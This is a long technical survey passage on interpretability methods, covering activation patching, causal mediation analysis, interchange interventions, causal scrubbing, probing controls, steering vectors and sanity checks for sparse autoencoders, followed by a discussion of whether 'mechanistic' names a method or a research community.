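$$\text{indirect} = y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{man}}) - y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{nurse}})$$

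Vig and colleagues divided each effect by the original value of y, because y varied a lot between prompts. The total effect for the nurse prompt was therefore about (13.1 − 0.14)/0.14, or 92.6.

Denoising measures the indirect effect. In the Colosseum experiment, changing the prompt from the Louvre to the Colosseum has a total effect of 4.0, and the component's indirect effect is 3.0. The share of 3/4 is the indirect effect divided by the total effect.

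Noising gives the direct effect. If we run the Colosseum prompt with the component's activation from the Louvre prompt and the score is 2.5, the direct effect is 2.5 − (−1.0) = 3.5. The direct effect of 3.5 and the indirect effect of 3.0 add up to 6.5, but the total effect is 4.0. They add up to the total only if noising lowers the score by as much as denoising raises it. Here noising lowers it by 0.5 and denoising raises it by 3.0, which suggests that another component can do much of what this one does. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions can give very different results, which is the same point as the statistical one that direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total.

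For attention heads, Vig and colleagues found that the effects of changing each head separately did approximately add up to the effect of changing them together, which surprised them in such a nonlinear model. They tested the heads on sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer. Changing 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all of them.

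Neurons, by contrast, worked in combination. Changing about 4% of them together was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. In GPT-2 small, the effects of changing each neuron separately added up to 4.0, while changing them all together had an effect of 112.3, so patching one neuron at a time would have missed most of the effect.

Mediation analysis is easier in a neural network than in medicine. A doctor can't observe the same patient with and without the drug, so statisticians need assumptions to estimate the drug's effect. As Vig and colleagues note, a researcher can run the same sentence through a model under any intervention and compare the outputs.

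### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An interchange intervention also copies an activation between two runs, but it is used to test whether the network follows a particular algorithm. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced the method in a study of negation. "Dancing" implies "moving", but negation reverses the implication, so "not moving" implies "not dancing". A simple algorithm first works out how the two words are related, then reverses the relation if the sentence contains "not".

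They wanted to know whether a BERT model trained on the task did the same. If one of its vectors stores the relation between the words, replacing it with the vector from an example with the opposite relation should reverse the model's answer, while using one from an example with the same relation should leave it unchanged. They tried about 7 million swaps at the most promising location, one for each pair drawn from 2,678 examples.

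The model behaved exactly as the algorithm predicted within four groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 examples would have been less than one hundred-millionth. The match is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the largest group contains under 4% of the examples. Larger groups may exist, since the search was not exhaustive and covered all pairs at only one location.

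*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) connected these swaps to causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more complicated one. Its example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the result at a location L, and then adds z.

Suppose the network is processing (1, 2, 3), for which the answer is 6. We replace the activation at L with the one from (4, 5, 6). If L holds x + y, the network should now compute 9 + 3 = 12. If L holds only x, the network should compute 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If the network does not use L, the answer should stay at 6.

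An answer of 12 does not settle the matter, because L could also hold x + z, which would give 10 + 2 = 12. A swap from (4, 5, 9) tells the two apart, as x + y still predicts 12 but x + z predicts 13 + 2 = 15. The hypothesis is correct only if the network and the simple model agree for every pair of inputs a and a′:

$$N_{L \leftarrow a'}(a) = C_{S \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

Here N is the network with the activation at L taken from its run on a′, and C is the simple model with its intermediate sum S computed from a′.

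In an ordinary patching experiment, the researcher would report that the first swap moved the answer from 6 to 12, two-thirds of the way to the 15 the network gives for (4, 5, 6). This shows that L affects the answer, but not what information L holds. Causal abstraction uses the same operation in a stricter test, where the researcher must predict the new output.

The test is hard to pass in practice. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied it to two models on a difficult reasoning task: a BERT model that was 88% accurate and an older kind of network that was 46% accurate. They tested each step of a logical algorithm on all pairs drawn from 1,000 examples. For almost every step, BERT matched the algorithm on a substantial subset of the examples, and the older network matched it on much smaller subsets. Probes could read the result of one step from nearly every location tested in BERT, but swaps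 showed that the model used it at only a few.

Swapping whole vectors or neurons can fail if the network spreads a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) therefore also defines distributed interchange interventions, which can swap a direction in activation space without changing the rest of the activation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) searches for such directions.

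| | Activation patching | Causal mediation analysis | Interchange intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run that supplies the activation | Source | The prompt after the change ("man") | Source |
| Run that receives it | Destination | The original prompt ("nurse") | Base |
| What the researcher copies | A component's activation | The mediator's value | The location matched to a variable |
| Usual result | Share of the gap restored | Indirect effect | Agreement with a simpler model |

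### Causal tracing and the question of credit

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a patching method they called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They took prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle", and added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". They then restored one internal state at a time to its value in the run without noise.

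Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points, recovering 47% of the loss. At that token, the feed-forward layers had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for attention.

"Causal tracing" is mostly a new name for causal mediation analysis. Meng and colleagues described their method as causal mediation analysis, reported total and indirect effects, and cited Vig and colleagues. Yonatan Belinkov co-authored both papers. Meng and colleagues introduced the use of noise, so researchers don't have to write a second prompt, but the results depend on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda cite evidence that slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used can leave the model able to give the right answer.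 They advise against the name "causal tracing" because some people use it for the version with noise and others for any denoising experiment.

Saphra and Wiegreffe give patching as an example of confusion about where methods came from. In 2022 Neel Nanda's popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues, although both Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had applied it to neural networks two years earlier. Meng and colleagues did not encourage this mistake, since they named their predecessor in their paper. Nanda's 2024 guide with Heimersheim cites the earlier papers. The 2022 guide also classified patching as mechanistic, but not Meng and colleagues' fact-editing method, which relied on patching.

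### Path patching and causal scrubbing

Path patching changes what one component sends to another while leaving the first component's other effects alone. Suppose patching head A changes the output. A may write to the output directly, or it may only affect head B, which writes to the output. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases, because a change to A spreads to everything that comes after it. Path patching changes only the input that B receives from A. If the output barely changes, A must be acting mainly through another route.

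*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) credits path patching to Wang and colleagues' study of indirect objects and to later work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Although path patching is a new test compared with patching whole components, it measures what statisticians already called path-specific effects, which Vig and colleagues had recommended studying in networks. Meng and colleagues measured one such effect when they held the feed-forward layers at their noisy values and restored a state elsewhere.

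Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a complete hypothesis about how a network does a task. It replaces many activations at once, choosing replacements that should not hurt performance if the hypothesis is true. In the addition example, the hypothesis is that L matters only because it holds x + y. When the network processes (1, 2, 3), we can replace the activation at L with the one from (2, 1, 7), since x + y is 3 in both cases. If a part of the network is irrelevant under the hypothesis, we can replace its activation with the one from an arbitrary input. If performance falls, the hypothesis is incomplete.

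For a single location, causal scrubbing is a special case of the test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, because it uses only swaps that should preserve the behaviour, while that test also allows swaps that should change the answer. Causal scrubbing is new in testing the entire hypothesis at once, including its claims about what does not matter. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat it as a way to confirm a proposed circuit, and recommend patching components one at a time to find the circuit.

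### Attribution patching and saliency

Patching every component separately takes a long time in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the results from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. If a is a component's activation and m is the score, the estimated effect of patching it is

$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{altered}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{altered}}$$

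Suppose the activation is a single number, 3 in the clean run and 1 in the altered run, and the gradient is 1.2. The estimate is (3 − 1) × 1.2 = 2.4, but patching the component in the Colosseum example raised the score by 3.0. The estimate would be exact if the score changed at a constant rate between the two activations.

Attribution patching can also miss an effect entirely. If a component affects the score only when its activation exceeds 2, the gradient at 1 is zero and so is the estimate, even though patching the activation to 3 would change the score. For this reason, it is safer to use attribution patching to shortlist components and then patch them.

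Saliency methods make the same kind of approximation. A common variant of the saliency map multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value to estimate how much the score would fall if the pixel were set to zero. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic" to distinguish his work from saliency maps, but attribution patching uses the same mathematics. The remaining differences are that attribution patching scores internal activations instead of pixels, and that researchers can choose the altered prompt to isolate a particular fact.

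### A unified view of attribution

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that such overlaps are common. XAI researchers score parts of the input, mechanistic researchers score components, and researchers in data-centric AI score training examples. Zhang and colleagues find that all three groups use the same basic techniques:

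| Technique | Parts of the input | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one item and measure the effect | Cover part of an image | Remove an example and retrain | Activation patching |
| Average an item's contribution over many combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Estimate the effect from gradients | Saliency maps | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
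| Fit a linear model to the effects of many changes | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Zhang and colleagues expect the main practical benefit to be that solutions in one field could help the others. For example, XAI has methods that use second derivatives to measure how two parts of an input interact, but their paper lists no equivalent for components. Such a method might help with cases like GPT-2's neurons, whose combined effect was far larger than the sum of their separate effects.

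Zhang and colleagues also discuss the view that the fields are better kept separate, since each has its own aims and natural comparisons. For example, someone who scores components may learn more from comparing the results with those of network pruning methods than with saliency maps. They accept that such comparisons are easier when we look at each field separately, but reply that a unified view is still possible and can suggest new research directions.

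Their case is convincing for methods that give each item a score. It does not cover every use of patching, because a score for location L in the addition network would not show that L holds x + y. Geiger and colleagues made this objection to attribution methods in 2021. In their experiments, a gradient method generally gave high scores to the locations where swaps had succeeded, but the scores did not show what those locations represented.

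### A partial merger

The vocabularies have moved closer together. *Causal Abstraction*, subtitled "A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability", makes interchange interventions central to that foundation. It also defines the operation that path patching needs, the recursive interchange intervention, which sets a component to the value it would have had under another swap. *PatchLens*, from November 2026, presents activation patching as an application of causal mediation analysis.

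Some researchers use "activation patching" only for copying an activation from another run, while *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* also uses it for setting activations to zero or to an average.

Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to adopt more of the language of causal inference, especially computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels. Suppose a model sometimes refuses harmful requests. At the first level, we find that an activation correlates with refusal. At the second, we change the activation and find that the model refuses more often. At the third, we take a prompt on which the model complied and ask what change would have made it refuse.

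They place patching on the second level. It supports a claim about the average effect of a particular change on the tested prompts, but it does not show that researchers have found *the* mechanism for refusal or that the result will hold for new prompts. They recommend that papers state exactly which quantity they measure, which interventions they allow, and which other explanations would fit the same results.

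Joshi and colleagues also say that claims at the third level are largely impossible to verify without additional information. This is compatible with Vig and colleagues' point that we can rerun a model on the same sentence under any intervention, as long as we distinguish activations from concepts. We can always rerun a prompt with a different activation. But to find out what would have happened if only the prompt's sentiment had been different, we need to know which change to the activation alters sentiment without also altering, say, the topic.

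### Activations that no input would produce

A patched network combines activations from two inputs, and the combination may never occur in normal use. In the addition example, moving x + y = 9 into the run on (1, 2, 3) should leave the network in the same state as the ordinary input (4, 5, 3). But L might also contain a trace of the third number. The patched network would then hold a trace of 6 at L and the number 3 elsewhere, a combination no single input would produce. If the network did not answer 12, the hypothesis might be wrong, or the contradiction might have disrupted a network that normally adds the way we proposed.

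Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching between similar prompts partly because it tends to keep activations closer to normal than ablation does, though they can still be abnormal. A network can also respond to an intervention in ways it would not otherwise behave. They cite a study in which other components made up for about 70% of the effect of a disrupted one. At that rate, disrupting a component that normally adds 1.0 to the score would lower the score by only 0.3.

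Even if the activations are realistic, patching one location at a time can't detect every kind of interaction. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much it misses when the output is a polynomial of degree three or less in the activations at several locations. For two locations with activations a and b, the polynomial can have ten terms, and three of them (ab, a²b and ab²) involve both activations. If a and b are both zero in the altered run, patching either one leaves all three terms at zero. The paper finds that if the connections between locations are linear apart from a constant, patching single locations misses 30% of the possibilities for two locations and 71.4% for five.

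Patching several locations together can reveal these interactions, as it did for the neurons in GPT-2. But five locations have 32 combinations of clean and altered activations, and many of these may not correspond to any real input. Researchers still disagree about how much such combinations reveal. Strict causal abstraction requires the network to match the simple model under every swap, however unusual the resulting state. If an explanation is meant to cover only ordinary inputs, a failure in a state that those inputs never produce may not count against it.

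## Probes and steering vectors, and the control experiments each field had to learn

Researchers use probes to read a property from a neural network's activations, and they add steering vectors to the activations to change the network's behavior. Both methods can appear to work for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned. NLP and explainable AI (XAI) researchers published control experiments for this problem in 2018 and 2019. Mechanistic interpretability researchers met the same problem with sparse autoencoders, and many of their controls date from 2025 and 2026.

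### What a high score can mean

A linear probe for parts of speech takes the activation h at each word and computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

which gives a probability for each part of speech. Training on labelled sentences adjusts A and b but leaves the network's own weights alone.

Suppose the probe correctly labels 97% of the words in new sentences. The network may have learned to tell nouns from verbs. Or its activations may only preserve the identity of the current word, in which case the probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun. If the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them, whatever the network has learned.

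### Random encoders

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained recurrent networks with one with random weights. They trained probes to predict parts of speech and 1,327 grammatical tags that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The random network was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained network on parts of speech and 8 points behind on the grammatical tags.

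With 1% of the training data, probes on the random network did worse than probes on any trained network, and even worse than a rule that gives each word its most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes with plenty of data were memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To check, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from an activation. These probes did best on the random network, which scrambles its input but does not discard it.

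### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the network and changed the labels. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it in every sentence. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. The network can't have learned these labels from language, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

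$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

Suppose one probe scores 97% on real labels and 90% on random ones, and another scores 92% and 60%. The first is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 7 points, so memorising words could explain most of its accuracy. The second has a selectivity of 32 points, so it is better evidence that the activations represent parts of speech.

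Hewitt and Liang found differences of this size on ELMo, a recurrent language model:

| Probe | Network | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with a much smaller hidden layer | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
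| Linear | Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second. The selectivities suggest that this is because words are easier to identify from the first layer, rather than because it represents parts of speech better. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably make larger probes more selective.

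The last row shows why random labels cannot replace random networks as a control. A linear probe on the untrained layers was fairly selective, although those layers had learned nothing about context. Random labels test how much the probe can memorise, so a random network is still needed to test whether training made a difference.

Other NLP researchers objected to parts of the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but always has the same label in a control task. A control task is therefore unlike a real linguistic task, because its ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how few bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects how hard the labels are to learn, and researchers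 don't need to tune the probe until it is selective.

Selectivity can also lead to the wrong conclusion. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that has the language model produce the label. The probe scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. If that were true, the probe should learn random labels equally well from any representation.

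Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt them to the shortcuts a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help the model when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of about 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

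### Removing what the probe found

Neither control shows that a network uses the information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests this by removing a property from the activations and checking whether the network gets worse at its task. For example, it tested whether BERT needs parts of speech to predict a missing word. It found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

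Interventions need controls too. Removing any set of directions does some damage, so researchers have to compare that damage with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Changing a direction can also create an effect that does not normally occur. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues in which a direction combines a part that tracks a concept but does not affect the output with a part that could affect the output but is normally inactive. Copying an activation along this direction carries the signal from the first part to the second and changes the answer, although the network does not normally use that route.

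### Saliency maps and random weights

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published similar tests for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and working back, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In another test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. A map that explains what a classifier has learned should change in both tests.

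Plain gradient maps passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, produced maps that barely changed. These maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which a simple edge detector can also do without using the classifier.

The random-network control tests for a different problem in each field. If a probe succeeds on a network with random weights, the information is in the activations, but training did not put it there. If a saliency map stays the same after the classifier's weights are randomized, the map does not depend on what the classifier has learned, so it can't explain the classifier's decision.

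### Probes without labels

Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones without using any labels. For each question, researchers save the activations for a version answered "yes" and a version answered "no". They train a linear classifier to give the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and minimise

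$$\left(p^+ - (1-p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small if the probabilities add up to about 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. With $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

This is a form of probing in which only the training objective is new, since it still trains a classifier on fixed activations. It is therefore still unclear what the probe has found, and this problem is more pressing without labels. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that many properties unrelated to truth can satisfy the objective perfectly. When they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to each film review, the method often learned to tell which word was there instead of whether the review was positive.

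### Word arithmetic, concept vectors and steering

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Saphra and Wiegreffe see the influence of this work in steering vectors, which also represent a concept as a difference between vectors that can be added to another vector.

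The simplest steering vector is the difference in means. Suppose a network's activations average (3, 1) for positive reviews and (1, 2) for negative ones. The difference is w = (2, −1). To make the network respond as if a review were more positive, researchers replace its activation h with

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

With α = 0.5, an activation of (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5). The same vector can detect the concept, because activations from positive reviews have a higher projection onto w.

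TCAV, the XAI method from 2018, finds its direction v by training a linear classifier to separate the activations for, say, striped images from those for random images. To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, researchers take each photograph of a zebra and calculate

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial h} \cdot v$$

where m is the zebra score. The result is positive if a small move towards "striped" would raise the score. If this holds for 80 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. TCAV therefore estimates from the gradient what a steering experiment measures by making the change.

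TCAV included a control from the start, because any set of images, even a random one, gives some direction. It repeats the procedure with many sets of random images and rejects concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from chance.

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, which steers language models using directions for concepts such as honesty. One of its methods takes the differences between pairs of activations and finds the direction along which they vary most. Yonatan Belinkov welcomed the work as important but complained that Zou and colleagues had ignored about five years of research on the same topics. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the ignored research included direct precedents and improved baselines.

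### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a large comparison with such baselines. It tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published labels for sparse autoencoder latents. The other methods had 144 training texts per concept, half of which expressed it. The test texts also included misleading cases that used a related word in another sense.

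The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
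|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier that only counts words | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| Method from representation engineering | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

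The word counter did almost as well at detection as the best methods without using any activations, so a high detection score on these texts is weak evidence of what a model represents. The linear probe was excellent at detection but poor at steering, which shows that a direction that separates two groups of activations may not change the model's behaviour in the intended way.

Sparse autoencoders scored low on detection partly because of the automatic labels. The score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used the training texts to choose a latent, though steering did not improve. They acknowledge that the labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

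Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call *Steering LLMs?* a partial rebuttal of AxBench. When they selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, sparse autoencoders steered nearly as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that scored 0.615 for steering in AxBench. This suggests that sparse autoencoders contain better steering directions than the AxBench results indicated. Researchers had hoped to find such directions without labelled examples, and this result does not show that they can.

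The choice of method still matters in later tests. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark in which researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Differences in means scored 84.5 when calculated from ordinary activations and 42.3 when calculated from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. But the two versions used different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap.

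### Sparse probes against ordinary probes

Researchers can also train a probe on a few latents instead of the whole activation. They hoped these sparse probes would generalise better, because each latent is supposed to represent a meaningful concept. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, checked this by training probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and testing them on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Linear probes on the original activations did better than the sparse probes, and also took little compute to train.

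*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested whether sparse autoencoders have an advantage in other difficult settings. Sparse probes did better than ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing or combining the best gave no consistent improvement. Sparse autoencoders also seemed useful for finding poor-quality data and misleading correlations, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

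The blog post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how this happened. The researchers had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, and promising results misled them several times. Each time, the advantage disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

Different baselines may also explain some disagreements between studies. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study in which sparse probes beat probes that used only the activation at the last token. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the advantage of sparse probes shrank when the ordinary probes could combine information from all the tokens. The studies differed in other ways too, so the baseline may not be the only cause.

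### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-network test to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of those models. In some versions, they kept the trained word vectors and randomised everything else. In another control, they gave the model fresh random noise at every token instead of a consistent vector for each word.

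For 100 latents from each autoencoder, a language model described what activated the latent. It then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts had activated it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations were also often similar for the trained and randomised versions.

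In the randomised models, many latents responded to only one token or a few, whereas latents in the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A latent that activates only on "dog" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even in a randomised network that has learned nothing about dogs. A high average score is therefore not enough to show that sparse autoencoders find something of value in trained models, though Heap and colleagues do not claim that they find nothing.

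### Random parts in the autoencoder

A similar test randomises the autoencoder and leaves the language model unchanged. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) begins with artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four kinds of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, mostly the common ones in each case.

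For real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B, they compared normal training with three restricted versions. One kept the dictionary vectors at their random starting values. Another kept the encoder's directions random; these directions largely determine when each latent is active. A "soft-frozen" version let each dictionary vector change, as long as its cosine similarity to its starting value stayed at or above 0.8.

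The restricted autoencoders scored close to normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. But most of the near-matches come from the soft-frozen version, which is far from random. A vector of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, and training can set the direction of that component. The soft-frozen version's encoder could also learn freely.

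The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some tests. In one comparison, they explained 58–60% of the variation, while normal training explained 85%. The frozen dictionary scored 0.57–0.62 for editing facts, but it matched normal training on sparse probing in one setting, at 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will line up with a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves.

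### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. If we test 1,000 unrelated quantities at the usual 5% level, about 50 should look significant.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces this with a randomly initialised BERT model and 300 film-review sentences. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A standard correction would remove the weak correlations. Results well above chance but no better than a random network's are more difficult to deal with. If a probe scores 78% on a trained network and 74% on random ones, the relevant difference is the 4 points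 between them, not the 28 points above chance.

The paper recommends comparing results with an explicit null model. Researchers can analyse B random networks in the same way as the trained one and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that do at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If the trained network beats all 20 random networks, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. For probing, this kind of test eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Alternatives that need less compute include randomising a single block of the network, rotating its activations at random and shuffling the labels. Each null model tests something different. Randomising one block, for example, can show whether an effect depends on what that block learned.

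A null test can't show which of two explanations is correct if both pass it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper problem, since incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well.

### Would the older literature have saved time?

Simple baselines are the strongest evidence that mechanistic researchers could have found these controls sooner. Linear probes were standard in NLP long before sparse autoencoders became popular in 2023, and comparing the two required no new technique. Representation engineering could have included the same kind of comparison from the start. Random networks were also a familiar control, and Heap and colleagues cite the 2018 saliency tests as the model for their own.

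Heap and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers had already compared trained and random transformers in 2023, when they introduced their first large dictionaries. The method passed that test because the descriptions of latents scored clearly better for the trained model, but that model had only one layer. In the Pythia experiments, too, the random versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, and the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. In another study, on chess games, sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Someone who knew the NLP literature would have run the same test in 2023 and might also have been reassured by the result.

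Some controls also had to be new. An ordinary probe has no dictionary to freeze. Nor does it reconstruct the activations, whereas an autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction can change a model's output even if nobody edits a latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend adding only the intended change to the original activation:

$$h' = h + D(a' - a)$$

Here D is the dictionary, and a and a′ are the latents' strengths before and after the edit.

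Knowing the older work would probably have led researchers to compare sparse autoencoders with linear probes and differences in means sooner, and those comparisons did the most to lower expectations of sparse autoencoders. It would have helped less with random controls, because researchers had to find out which parts to randomise and at what scale the scores stopped being informative. Even for baselines, it might not have been enough. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes comparisons with simpler methods that still misled the researchers until they put as much effort into those methods as into the one they hoped would win.

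## Does "mechanistic" name a method or a community?

Besides its technical senses, "mechanistic" has two cultural ones, which depend on who did the research or which field it belongs to. The narrow cultural sense covers work from the mechanistic interpretability community, and the broad one covers interpretability research of any kind. Suppose two researchers train the same linear probe on the same model, but one entered the field through AI alignment and the other through NLP. Both probes are mechanistic in the broad cultural sense, but only the first is mechanistic in the narrow one.

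Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that "mechanistic" acquired both cultural senses between 2020 and 2024. They blame a historical accident, in which a research programme that was new in computer vision moved into NLP, where other researchers were already pursuing much the same aims.

### From images to language

When Chris Olah introduced the term, most machine-learning researchers treated image classification as the core of their field and language as an application. In an earlier count by Saphra, more than three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. The reputation of interpretability therefore depended on saliency maps, and Olah recalls a senior colleague at Google who dismissed the whole subject because of them. Olah wanted a name that would persuade such people to reconsider.

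The contrast with saliency maps made sense for images but much less for language models, which the Circuits researchers turned to in 2021. NLP researchers had borrowed saliency maps too, but for about five years had relied mainly on probes, attention weights, the geometry of activations and the study of individual neurons. Mechanistic researchers now use all of these.

Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the newcomers differed from NLP researchers more in culture than in method. Many came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. MATS, a training programme for alignment research that began in 2021, was a common way into the field. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's slides, self-described mechanistic papers first appeared at an academic conference in 2023. By then, NLP researchers had held five BlackboxNLP workshops.

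Ignorance of the literature was only one reason for the separation. Some alignment researchers opposed publishing any interpretability results because they feared the results would help others build more dangerous systems. Until 2024, ACL restricted how authors could share preprints, which discouraged people used to posting their work immediately. Saphra and Wiegreffe also suggest that mechanistic researchers took NLP researchers' silence on their forums as a lack of interest, when many NLP researchers did not know the forums existed.

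### Evidence that the label follows people

Neel Nanda, a member of the mechanistic community, wrote in his 2022 guide that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" from the rest of the field, and pointed to its culture, research taste and standards of evidence. He did not give a strict technical definition separating the two.

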